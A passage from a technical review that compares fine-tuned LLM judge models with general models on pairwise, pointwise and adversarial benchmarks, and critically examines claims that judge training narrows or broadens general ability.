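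The pointwise column shows how much the range of training matters. Auto-J, which was trained on single answers as well as pairs, correlated at 0.591 with the labels on Prometheus's test, slightly better than GPT-3.5. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained only on pairs, correlated at about 0.385, far below GPT-4's 0.743. Kim and colleagues measured 0.450 on the same kind of test for Llama-2-Chat 13B, which had no judge training, so a weak result was normal for small models of that generation. PandaLM's scores had some relation to quality even though it was trained to name a winner rather than to give scores.

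On MT-Bench, the multi-turn test, the fine-tuned judges scored 48.7% to 55.2% and GPT-4 scored 66.9%, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. But when Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus on the MT-Bench votes, it beat the model it was fine-tuned from by about 5 points. The two studies used different procedures, but the second gives no sign that judge training made Prometheus worse at judging conversations, which the original model already did poorly.

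The general models have no such weakness. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-mini stay within about 5 points of GPT-4 on every pairwise test, and close to it on the pointwise test, without any training in the formats. This is probably the most useful result in the table for someone who can't predict what kind of verdict they will need.

### Answers that look better than they are

Huang and colleagues next used LLMBar to look for bias toward style. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built this benchmark from 419 pairs of answers in which only one answer follows the instruction. One pair answers the question of what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The correct answer is a single sentence, "There was an independence referendum." The other is a long paragraph about Catalan culture, the economy and the independence movement that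 leaves out what happened that day.

A hundred of the pairs, the Natural set, come from existing preference data. The other 319 are adversarial, and Zeng and colleagues made them in four ways:

- For Neighbor (134 pairs), they took a weak model's answer to the instruction and set it against a better-written answer to a similar but different instruction.
- For GPTInst (92), GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it.
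- For GPTOut (47), GPT-4 wrote an answer that was meant to look right and be useless.
- For Manual (46), they wrote the pairs by hand.

Zeng and colleagues then removed the easy cases. They had four ChatGPT-based graders judge each candidate pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. Human experts still agreed on 95% of a sample of the adversarial pairs, so the correct answers are not debatable. But because of this filter, a model that judges like ChatGPT should score well below 50%, the chance level.

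The next table compares the fine-tuned judges with two general models that Zeng and colleagues tested with their simplest prompt. The DeBERTa row shows a small classifier that Huang and colleagues trained themselves.

| Model | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Natural (not adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 23.1% | 26.1% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 62.0% |
| PandaLM-7B | 16.5% | 21.7% | 42.6% | 26.1% | 59.0% |
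| Auto-J-13B | 20.9% | 21.7% | 46.8% | 23.9% | 70.0% |
| Prometheus-7B | 22.4% | 17.4% | 27.7% | 32.6% | 53.0% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 26.9% | 42.4% | 55.3% | 34.8% | 62.0% |
| ChatGPT | 17.9% | 29.3% | 43.6% | 37.0% | 79.0% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 19.0% | 25.5% | 55.3% | 30.4% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4 | 64.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.0% | 93.5% |

On the adversarial sets, the four fine-tuned judges score between 16.5% and 46.8%, and GPT-4 scores between 64.2% and 76.6%. (Huang and colleagues label their GPT-4 row as the November 2023 model, but its scores match to the decimal those Zeng and colleagues published for the June version, so they probably took the scores from there.) A score far below chance means the judge consistently prefers the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues infer that the judges' good in-domain results may also rest on superficial features.

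It is hard to blame fine-tuning for the judges' low adversarial scores, because two general models score almost as low. Averaged over the four adversarial sets, ChatGPT scores 32.0% and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat 32.6%, while the fine-tuned judges, which have far fewer parameters than the 70B model, score 25% to 31%. A preference for polish over substance was common among models of 2023, and only the best general models were mostly free of it. The gap is wider on the Natural set, where the fine-tuned judges trail the two general models by 7 to 26 points, but a difference in size could also explain that.

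Zeng and colleagues had also tested the 13B version of Prometheus in its own format, in which it graded each answer separately against a rubric about following the instruction. It averaged 47.7% on the adversarial sets, counting equal scores as half right, and 59.7% when given a reference answer written by GPT-4. Many of its verdicts were ties. When it had the reference and picked a side, it was right about two times in three. Huang and colleagues used the smaller Prometheus, put both answers into one prompt and supplied no reference, and got an average of 25%. Part of the gap between 59.7% and 25% is due to GPT-4's reference answers. The rest suggests that an unfamiliar prompt can make a judge look more biased than it is.

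In the 2024 version, Huang and colleagues argue that the bias arises because a language model learns to write fluent, detailed text and so comes to favor it when judging. Their evidence is that the DeBERTa classifier, which was never a text generator, does better "by a large margin," but the table shows a substantial lead over JudgeLM only on GPTInst. On Neighbor, the largest of the four adversarial sets, DeBERTa gets five more pairs right out of 134, and on GPTOut four more out of 47. It scores below chance on three of the four sets.

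The preference data seem at least as likely a cause. Zeng and colleagues tested two reward models, which output a preference score and no text. The one trained on human preferences averaged 38.0% on the adversarial sets, and the one trained on a language model's preferences averaged 31.1%. If people and teacher models usually favor the more polished of two ordinary answers, any model trained on their choices will learn to do the same, whether or not it can write. The 2025 version of the study omits both the DeBERTa row and the explanation. By then, Singh and colleagues were describing newer fine-tuned judges as more robust to common biases than frontier models with a judging prompt.

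### Judging one quality at a time

Users often care about one quality, such as whether an answer is true or safe. Huang and colleagues tested how well Auto-J and Prometheus judge specific qualities, using HaluEval (factual errors in question answering, summaries and dialogue), ToxicChat (toxicity) and SALAD-Bench (choosing the safer of two answers). They ran each judge twice, once with its usual prompt and once with a prompt that named the quality to look for. The table shows the judges' accuracy.

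| Test | Auto-J, usual prompt | Auto-J, specific prompt | Prometheus-7B, usual prompt | Prometheus-7B, specific prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | 59.60% | 58.30% | 48.90% | 47.90% | 57.50% | 72.50% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.47% | 53.10% | 46.60% | 44.50% | 62.60% | 72.00% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 64.50% | 63.10% | 53.40% | 51.00% | 72.10% | 84.50% |
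| ToxicChat | 87.70% | 87.40% | 81.20% | 77.10% | 95.10% | 94.50% |
| SALAD-Bench | 71.77% | 86.88% | not run | not run | 95.54% | 98.75% |

JudgeLM scored 82.45% on SALAD-Bench and PandaLM scored 57.03%. Auto-J narrowly beat GPT-3.5 on the HaluEval questions, but the fine-tuned judges trailed both commercial models in every other comparison, even though Huang and colleagues searched for a score threshold for each judge on HaluEval and ToxicChat. Prometheus did especially badly for a model whose purpose is to apply a given criterion.

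Huang and colleagues rely most on the comparison between prompts. Naming the quality lowered the scores in the first four rows by at most 4 points, and they conclude that Auto-J and Prometheus "have lost the general instruction-understanding ability". The results fit a judge that assesses overall quality in the same way whatever the prompt asks for.

The SALAD-Bench result doesn't fit that account. The specific prompt raised Auto-J's score from 71.77% to 86.88%, cutting its errors by more than half. A model that could no longer follow a new instruction would not have improved like this. Auto-J may have needed a fuller explanation than it got for HaluEval and ToxicChat, where Huang and colleagues added only a few words to its template, asking it to grade the response "about factuality" or "about safety". For SALAD-Bench they wrote out what makes a response unsafe, listing profanity, insults,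 threats and targeted offense.

Huang and colleagues also didn't run GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with a general prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much a few words about factuality would have helped a model whose understanding is intact. Grading a single criterion is also still hard for general models. *RubricEval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, with no judge training, scored only 55.97% on the hard part of a test that asks whether a response meets one specific requirement.

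### Requests to reason first, and worked examples

General models often do better when the prompt asks them to reason before answering or includes a few worked examples. In this case, the prompt included two to four examples chosen at random from the training data. Accuracy on PandaLM's test changed as follows.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reason first | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 68.17% | 68.03% | 41.14% |
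| PandaLM-7B | 68.97% | 68.03% | 68.97% |
| Auto-J-13B | 72.17% | always reasons first | 68.37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.36% | 69.97% | 70.67% |
| GPT-4 | 75.78% | 77.08% | 64.86% |

JudgeLM's and PandaLM's performance didn't drop under the "reason first" prompt because they didn't follow it. The prompt called for JudgeLM's explanation on the first line and the two scores on the next, but JudgeLM still wrote the scores first, as in training. This is the study's best direct evidence that the judges don't follow instructions, because the request was simple and explicit, and readers can see the failure in the output without interpreting accuracy figures.

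Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy by 27 points on PandaLM's test and by 14 on JudgeLM's own. PandaLM's accuracy stayed exactly the same, and Auto-J's fell by about 4 points. The JudgeLM paper had already found that a judge trained without reference answers did worse when the prompt included a helpful one, and several complete examples change the prompt far more than a reference answer does.

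Huang and colleagues contrast this with commercial models, which they say improve "by a large margin" with both worked examples and reasoning. But in their own figures, GPT-4 lost 11 points with worked examples, more than Auto-J or PandaLM, and GPT-3.5 lost 3 on JudgeLM's test. Zeng and colleagues found that one or two worked examples had no significant effect on LLMBar for any of the general models they tried. Asking for reasoning lowered GPT-4's average on the adversarial sets from 80.8% to 76.6%, because the model often reasoned its way to the more polished answer. So failing to gain from examples or reasoning doesn't by itself make a judge abnormal, though this doesn't explain JudgeLM's drop to 41.14% or its failure to change its output order.

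The 2025 version follows this up by including reasoning in the training. Huang and colleagues retrained JudgeLM's base model three times on the same scores: once without explanations, once with the original explanations moved in front of the scores, and once with new explanations from o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model. To get the new explanations, they gave o1-preview each score as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to that score.

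| Training data | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 82.74% | 72.67% | 44.25% | 85.57% |
| Original explanations, then scores | 82.26% | 70.77% | 41.45% | 75.15% |
| o1-preview's explanations, then scores | 77.96% | 66.46% | 37.90% | 72.39% |

Explanations made the judge worse on every test, and the stronger model's explanations hurt it most. This fits the classifier account well, because a classifier does not use reasoning. The method could equally be at fault. Training on explanations written to justify a known score teaches a model what justifications sound like, but the model must then write one before it has a score. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same first author, supports this second explanation. It let judges write their own reasoning and trained them with reinforcement learning,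 rewarding outputs that ended in the right verdict. On RewardBench, its Llama-3-8B judge scored 84.1% after this training, compared with 74.8% for the same model after imitating correct reasoning.

### The classifier experiment

The failures described so far suggest that fine-tuned judges are narrow but don't explain why. To show that such a judge is in essence a classifier, Huang and colleagues trained actual classifiers for comparison. They trained three models on each of the four judges' training sets.

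The first was Vicuna-7B trained in the normal way to write its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna-7B with its output layer replaced by one that can only choose a category or give a score. The third was DeBERTaV3-large, a model about 20 times smaller that reads text but isn't built to write it.

The two Vicuna versions differ less than it may seem. Both turn the prompt into a list of numbers, h, that summarizes what the model has read. The text-writing version then gives each token v in its vocabulary the probability

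p(v) = exp(u_v · h) / Σ_w exp(u_w · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the vectors u come from the original training on text. The classifying version gives each verdict k the probability

p(k) = exp(c_k · h) / Σ_j exp(c_j · h)

where the sum runs over the few possible verdicts and the vectors c start from scratch. If a judge writes its verdict before anything else, as JudgeLM does, the two procedures are nearly the same. The generating version has an advantage only if its vocabulary, or the reasoning it writes before the verdict, contributes something.

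Here are the results, with the released judge for each test in the first row.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test, new rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released judge | 82.39% | 68.97% | 53.6% | 0.869 |
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.44% | 72.37% | 47.6% | 0.815 |
| Vicuna, new classification layer | 82.16% | 70.87% | 46.8% | 0.831 |
| DeBERTa | 81.30% | 72.27% | 31.7% | 0.813 |
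| GPT-4 | 84.24% | 75.78% | 56.9% | 0.743 |

The two Vicuna versions are within 2 points of each other on every pairwise test. DeBERTa is about as accurate as they are on three of the four tests. It does worse on Auto-J's, possibly because many of those items exceed its 512-token limit, as Huang and colleagues suggest. On PandaLM's test, its accuracy is close to Vicuna's but its F1 is lower (51.75% against about 60%), as one would expect from a judge that rarely picks one of the verdicts.

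Huang and colleagues then compared the three trained models' verdicts with one another and with GPT-4's. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 was 83% to 85% between any two of the trained models, but only 64% to 65% between each of them and GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, the trained models' scores correlated at 0.954 to 0.977 with one another and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

On JudgeLM's test, the three models' F1 against the labels was 68% to 72%, so they agreed with one another more than with the labels. They shared many of their disagreements with the labels, even though one was a small model of a different design. Perhaps all three relied on the same surface cues, but noisy labels would produce the same pattern. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and it doesn't always give the same verdict on the same case. Three models that have learned its usual preferences will agree with one another on cases where its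 label departed from those preferences. Huang and colleagues don't report how closely two general models without judge training agree, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

In the experiment, a model that cannot hold a conversation, write a critique or follow a new instruction matched a 7-billion-parameter judge on three of the four builders' own benchmarks. High scores on those benchmarks are therefore not evidence that a judge has these abilities or uses them.

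The text-writing judge may still have abilities that a classifier lacks, because the experiment compares the two only on familiar material, and models that agree there can differ widely elsewhere. Later work on preference models found such differences. In *GRAM* (2025), the version with a scoring layer did better on data like its training set, while the text-writing version did better on RewardBench, which was new to both. *Think-J* compared the two designs on RewardBench after training them on the same preference data. A Llama-3-8B judge scored 54.6% when it wrote its verdict directly and 83.9% with a scoring layer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the text-writing version did better, scoring 83.5% against 77.3%. Gaps of 29 and 6 points in opposite directions would be hard to explain if text-writing judges were simply classifiers in another form.

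### Whether the judges had the ability to lose

Huang and colleagues repeatedly say that the judges have "lost" the ability to understand or follow instructions, but they never gave the same prompts to the parent models. They also didn't run any judge on a general benchmark such as IFEval or MMLU-Pro, so all their evidence about how well the judges understand or follow instructions comes from judging tasks.

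PandaLM ignores requests to reason first, but it probably did not lose the ability to follow them through fine-tuning. Its parent, LLaMA-7B, had no instruction training and may have ignored such requests too. The other three judges come from chat models, so they did have some instruction-following ability to lose, but how much is unclear. Vicuna-13B usually failed even to produce a pair of scores on request, so the smaller Vicuna-7B, from which JudgeLM-7B was trained, might well have ignored the request to put the explanation first.

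The age of the models also limits the findings. All four judges were fine-tuned from 2023 models that followed instructions poorly by current standards. Newer base models have more ability to lose, but they may also retain it better. The 2025 version added newer general models for comparison but no newer fine-tuned judges. It concludes that more training data might ease some of the limitations, but that there will always be domains and tasks the training didn't cover.

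Other studies do compare models before and after training, and they show that this kind of failure can happen. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), a model trained to flag harmful requests kept flagging them when the prompt asked whether the user was French, a question it would have answered correctly before training.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gives an example with more recent judges, fine-tuned from models dating from 2024 and 2025, that read the log of a failed AI agent and name the step where it went wrong. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B got 50.2% of 285 logs right. After fine-tuning, both Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 99.6% on tasks held out from their training. But when the logs continued the task past the original stopping point, with the error still at the same step, the fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by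 between 31 and 99 points. They had come to depend on where the agent's written reasoning stopped, an accidental feature of the logs, and the test on held-out tasks had not revealed this. They weren't simply naming the last step with reasoning, because their answers didn't move to the new end of the reasoning when it shifted.

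## The case that judging and general ability grow together

Two groups of developers agree that many fine-tuned judges are too narrow, but they blame the training data rather than judge training itself. Both would train a general model that also judges. In *CompassJudger-1*, Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) argue that a judge must be good at ordinary tasks to handle unfamiliar kinds of evaluation, as GPT-4 does. This is plausible, because finding the error in a proof takes reasoning, and applying a new rubric or verdict format takes instruction following.

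Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) claim in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* that learning to judge also makes a model better at other things, and they offer their own judge, RISE-Judge, as evidence. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) likewise concludes that judging and general ability can strengthen each other.

Researchers can test whether general training helps judging by adding general data to a judge's training and checking whether its verdicts improve. To test whether judge training helps general ability, they need to compare the judge with its parent model, as is usual, or with a model given an equal amount of other training.

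Comparing unrelated models can't settle either claim, because the models also differ in size and age. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) notes that people often pick judges by their general performance, and that studies conflict on whether models that generate well also judge well. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested safety judging on three datasets. On two of them, the average correlations between judging performance and knowledge benchmarks were 0.62 and 0.68, but there were many exceptions, and the paper found no consistent predictor across all three.

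### CompassJudger-1 and its data recipe

Cao and colleagues started with about 2 million candidate examples, including the training data of PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J. Some of the old verdicts came from weaker models such as ChatGPT, so they had Qwen2.5-72B, a larger open model, judge those answers again. They also sorted the questions by category and evened out the number in each.

The final set has about 900,000 examples, with critiques, reward data and general instruction data in a 1:3:1 ratio. Reward data are pairs of answers with the winner marked, usually without an explanation, though Cao and colleagues generated critiques for some pairs. They used SFT to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on this mixture.

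The mixture is meant to keep the judge from becoming rigid. Examples from a single judging dataset usually share one output format, which Cao and colleagues think is a key reason most judges struggle with unfamiliar evaluations.

They built a benchmark, JudgerBench, to test for this. Part A has about 1,500 pairs of answers, half in English and half in Chinese, that users of public chat arenas voted on. The judge only has to pick the winner of each pair. Part B takes 400 questions from four chat benchmarks, and ten models of similar strength answer each question. The judge has to follow each benchmark's prompt and verdict format, which may be a score or a choice among five grades of preference. GPT-4o's verdicts serve as the labels. The overall score averages four numbers: the accuracies on English votes, Chinese votes and part B, and the correlation between the judge's and GPT-4o's average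 scores for the ten models.

In their first ablation, Cao and colleagues varied the share of reward data in the training of the 7B judge.

| Share of reward data | RewardBench | JudgerBench |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.810 | 0.633 |
| 33% | 0.812 | 0.646 |
| 50% | 0.823 | 0.665 |
| 66% | 0.831 | 0.697 |
| 75% | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| 83% | 0.834 | 0.438 |

The 83% judge scores 0.3 points higher than the 66% judge on RewardBench but 26 points lower on JudgerBench. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have picked the worst judge in the table. Most of that drop must come from part B of JudgerBench. The 66% judge has the same scores as the released 7B model, which got 57.0% and 58.3% on the two halves of part A, so falling to chance (50%) on part A would have lowered its overall score by less than 4 points.

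Cao and colleagues report that too much reward data made the judge's outputs simplistic, like those of a reward model, and weakened its ability to write critiques. This is close to the "task-specific classifier" that Huang and colleagues described, and it shows that the makeup of the data can produce one. It doesn't show whether the damage came from the added reward data or from the smaller share of other data that resulted. Both benchmarks test only judging, so they can't show whether the model lost other abilities.

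The second ablation removed the general instruction data.

| Test | Without general data | With general data |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | 0.693 | 0.697 |
| AlignBench (chat in Chinese) | 0.590 | 0.624 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.487 | 0.562 |
| FoFo (following a required format) | 0.750 | 0.740 |
| WildBench (chat with real users' prompts) | −0.071 | 0.015 |
| Published chat average | 0.490 | 0.528 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that general data preserve the model's other abilities and also improve its judging. The first conclusion is well supported. The four chat tests average 0.439 without general data and 0.485 with them. The published chat averages understate this gain because they match the mean of all five rows, including judging.

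The improvement in judging is only 0.4 points. Cao and colleagues describe the judging score as covering both RewardBench and JudgerBench, but 0.697 is the released model's score on JudgerBench alone. With only about 750 pairs in each half of part A, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The result still suggests that a fifth of the training set can be general data without hurting judging. The score on FoFo, the test closest to instruction following, fell by a point.

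### High-scoring judges that could not change format

JudgerBench also exposed a weakness in some judges that did very well on RewardBench.

| Model | RewardBench | English votes | Chinese votes | Part B accuracy | JudgerBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, no judge training | 0.789 | 0.567 | 0.535 | 0.590 | 0.641 |
| CompassJudger-1-7B | 0.831 | 0.570 | 0.583 | 0.687 | 0.697 |
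| CompassJudger-1-32B | 0.854 | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.890 | 0.630 | 0.605 | no score | no score |
| Self-taught, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.900 | 0.443 | 0.570 | 0.598 | 0.620 |
| GPT-4o | 0.867 | 0.664 | 0.608 | source of the labels | 0.818 |

Many judge models did not follow the chat benchmarks' prompt templates, so the tests failed. Cao and colleagues write that some of these judges, though they generate text, "are no longer able to follow instructions to evaluate common subjective datasets". The clearest case is Skywork, which predicted English votes slightly better than CompassJudger-1-32B when it only had to give a choice, but has no score on part B. The Self-taught judge completed part B but scored below a general model a tenth its size.

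These failures support the case for varied training, since Qwen2.5-7B-Chat handled every format without any judge training. They are weaker evidence that the two judges lost ability in training, because Cao and colleagues didn't test the Llama models they were built on. CompassJudger-1's gains are also uneven. The 7B judge scored almost 10 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Chat on part B, where GPT-4o supplied the labels, but only 0.3 points higher on the English human votes.

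### RISE-Judge: varied prompts and two stages of training

Yu and colleagues used far less data, about 40,000 examples for their 32B judge. To address the fixed-prompt problem, they had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite the judging prompt. They aimed for about 60% of the rewrites to be in Chinese and the rest in English. They also aimed for a quarter to add detail to the criteria or replace them entirely, and for 15% to ask for the verdict in a different format, such as JSON.

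GPT-4o then judged pairs of answers whose better answer was already known, analyzing each answer step by step. For example, one instruction was to find the word "ravioli" in a sentence and make it bold, and GPT-4o correctly marked down an answer that also bolded "salad". Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders. They used the judgments that were right both times for the SFT stage, where the judge being trained learned the style of a step-by-step analysis. They saved the pairs that GPT-4o got wrong or judged inconsistently for the DPO stage. The better answer was equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one, so the judge couldn't use length to identify it.

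Yu and colleagues also trained on general chat data, using about one general example for every four judging examples. They included this data to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through new training.

In the DPO stage, the judge from the first stage wrote six judgments for each hard pair. Yu and colleagues paired right judgments with wrong ones and trained on

L = −log σ( β·[ log( P_θ(j⁺|x) / P₀(j⁺|x) ) − log( P_θ(j⁻|x) / P₀(j⁻|x) ) ] ) − α·log P_θ(j⁺|x)

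Here x is the judging prompt, including both answers, j⁺ is a judgment with the right verdict, and j⁻ is one with the wrong verdict. P_θ is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from the end of the SFT stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The settings were β = 0.1 and α = 0.2.

At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the first term is 0.69. If training makes j⁺ 100 times as likely as before and j⁻ a hundredth as likely, the bracket grows to 9.2 and the first term falls to 0.34. On its own, the first term could also fall while both judgments became less likely, as long as the wrong one fell faster. The second term, an ordinary SFT loss on the right judgment, counteracts this.

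One DPO example contains a description of three women who "talk on a brick street" and the question of whether it follows that the women are talking. Answer A is a long answer that it is impossible to tell, and answer B is an unexplained yes. The rejected judgment includes praise for A's detail, while the preferred one identifies A's misreading of the description. Training on examples like this plainly exercises reading and reasoning, so the claim that it has wider benefits deserves a serious test.

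On RewardBench, the two stages had very different effects:

| Model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no judge training | 87.0 |
| Base model + SFT | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct + DPO | 91.8 |
| Base model + SFT + DPO (RISE-Judge-32B) | 92.7 |

Most of the improvement came from DPO. RISE-Judge scored 98.8 on reasoning, up from 87.5 for the Instruct model, and 83.3 on the hard chat questions, up from 76.1. Both models scored 96.6 on the easier chat questions. RISE-Judge also did about equally well with three prompts, one in English and two in Chinese. All three asked for a choice between two answers, though, and Yu and colleagues list scoring single answers among the tasks on which their judge is not yet consistently precise.

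A right verdict doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues show a RewardBench item about the remainder when 2004 is divided by 12, which is 0 because 12 × 167 = 2004. The wrong answer assumes that 12 divides 2000 and arrives at 4. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, CompassJudger-1-32B and the SFT-only version all preferred the wrong answer. RISE-Judge-32B chose the right answer and identified the false assumption, but it also accepted the equation 2004 = 12 × 167 + 4. On R-I-S-E's model card, *RISE Judge Qwen2.5 7B*, the smaller judge also chooses the right answer, but only after calling the false assumption correct. The DPO stage sorts judgments by their verdicts alone, so it can reinforce flawed analysis.

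### Whether RISE-Judge's training raised its general ability

Yu and colleagues base their claim of a wider benefit on seven tests. GPT-4o graded the answers on AlignBench and MT-Bench, whose scores here are on a 100-point scale.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RISE-Judge-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 83.1 | 82.4 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, Chinese) | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, Chinese) | 82.3 | 83.4 |
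| BBH (reasoning) | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| AlignBench | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| Average | 83.1 | 83.4 |

The two models score about the same. RISE-Judge's lead of 0.3 points comes from the two Chinese knowledge tests, and without them it trails by 0.4. Yu and colleagues call the scores comparable, but also say that a small amount of judge data brought "significant improvements in general capabilities", similar to those from large-scale training. In the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, they still claim that the method enhances general capabilities.

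The table can't support that claim, because Yu and colleagues trained RISE-Judge from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, not Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The base model had been trained on text but not yet taught to follow instructions. Both models in the table were built from it, and the table doesn't show what it could do before any further training.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the base model, given a few worked examples in the prompt, scored 83.3 on MMLU, 84.5 on BBH and 92.9 on GSM8K. RISE-Judge scored lower by 0.9, 3.3 and 1.5 points respectively. The two groups ran their tests separately and may have used different prompts, so these gaps are not reliable evidence of a loss. But the base model's scores do show that it already had the knowledge and reasoning that readers might otherwise credit to the judge training.

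The chat tests are different, because base models are usually poor at conversation and RISE-Judge clearly learned it. But its training included general chat data, roughly 4,000 to 8,000 examples if the 4:1 ratio is right, and that may have been enough to teach a strong base model to chat. Testing this would require training the same base model on the chat data alone, and Yu and colleagues did not report such a model.

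Their Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct + DPO model would have been a cleaner test, because it differs from its parent only in judge training. It gained 4.8 points on RewardBench, but to save costs they ran their ablations on that benchmark alone, so its general scores are unknown.

The seven tests also don't include one dedicated to instruction following, the ability that Huang and colleagues say fine-tuned judges have lost. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists an IFEval score of 79.5 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but Yu and colleagues report no IFEval score for RISE-Judge.

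The results still support the more modest conclusion that training on mostly judging data can leave a model broadly capable, at least when some general data is included. Qwen's developers used over a million SFT examples, about 150,000 DPO pairs and a further round of reinforcement learning to make their Instruct models. Yu and colleagues came close to those models' scores on these seven tests with about 40,000 examples, most of them about judging.

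### Better-controlled experiments on learning to critique

Experiments outside the usual work on judge models come closer to isolating the effect of learning to evaluate. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) used 50,000 questions, mostly about math and science, paired with answers that were often wrong. It trained one copy of a base model to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of each answer, and trained other copies to write answers instead, including GPT-4o's. The table shows average scores on six math benchmarks.

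| Base model | Before training | Trained on GPT-4o's answers | Trained on GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Both kinds of training used GPT-4o as the teacher, so its knowledge alone doesn't explain the advantage of critiques. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) found the same advantage with critiques of many solutions to a single problem. Training on these critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 32.2% to 42.2%, while the model scored 22.9% after ordinary SFT on one problem.

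The benefit for instruction following was much smaller. Wang, Yue and Chen found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.6% on IFEval before training. The versions trained on answers scored 31.5% to 32.8%, and the version trained on critiques scored 33.5%. The starting models were also base models with a lot of room to improve. In addition, a model learns more math from a critique that points out flaws in a math solution and suggests corrections than from a choice between two chat answers.

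Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, ran a test closer to ordinary judge training, though with a model that also reads images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 40,000 pairs of answers and no general data, using reinforcement learning rather than having it imitate critiques. The reward was 90% for the right verdict and 10% for reasoning in a set format before answering. One control was rewarded only for the format. Another was trained with SFT on the same number of pairs, with GPT-written explanations.

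| Tests | Parent | Reward for format only | SFT on explanations | Reward for verdict and format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General visual questions | 58.6 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 60.7 |
| Image reasoning | 42.1 | 43.9 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
| Charts | 73.3 | 73.0 | 71.7 | 74.5 |
| Video reasoning | 46.3 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 53.2 |
| Judging | 61.3 | 62.6 | 62.0 | 68.1 |

This evidence that learning to judge can improve other abilities is much better than RISE-Judge's table, because the comparison includes the parent model and there was no chat data that could have caused the gains. About half of the improvement in image and video reasoning came from the format alone, but rewarding correct verdicts added between 1.5 and 3.7 points on each group of general tests. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that comparing two descriptions of an image taught the model to look more carefully. SFT on explanations, the more traditional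 way to train a judge, lowered two of the four general averages and barely improved judging.

The same experiments show that the two kinds of ability don't always rise together. ThinkLite-VL-7B, which has the same parent model but was trained on 70,000 general visual tasks, improved to 46.9 on image reasoning while its judging fell from 61.3 to 57.2. Judge training then raised its judging to 64.9 and slightly improved its general average. When general training came after judge training, it cut the judge's score from 68.1 to 62.9. During judge training, general performance peaked at around step 350 of 400 and then began to decline.

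## Whether agreement with the labels is agreement with people

Most of the judges described so far learned from a teacher model's verdicts, and developers still train judges this way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as its "gold-standard judge" and trains other judges on that model's verdicts for 100,000 data points. Testing such a judge on more of the teacher's verdicts shows how well it imitates the teacher. Its agreement with people depends on which pairs it judges differently from the teacher.

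### What agreement with a teacher can guarantee

In a hypothetical set of 100 answer pairs, the teacher agrees with people on 80 and the judge agrees with the teacher on 90. If ties aren't allowed, then whenever the judge disagrees with the teacher, it agrees with people if the teacher was wrong and disagrees with them if the teacher was right.

- If all ten departures fall on pairs the teacher got wrong, the judge agrees with people on 80 + 10 = 90 pairs.
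- If all ten fall on pairs the teacher got right, it agrees with people on 80 − 10 = 70.
- If the errors are independent, the judge departs on 8 of the teacher's 80 right verdicts and 2 of its 20 wrong ones, and agrees with people on 72 + 2 = 74.

In general, if a is the judge's agreement with the teacher, b the teacher's agreement with people and h the judge's agreement with people, then

a + b − 1 ≤ h ≤ 1 − |a − b|

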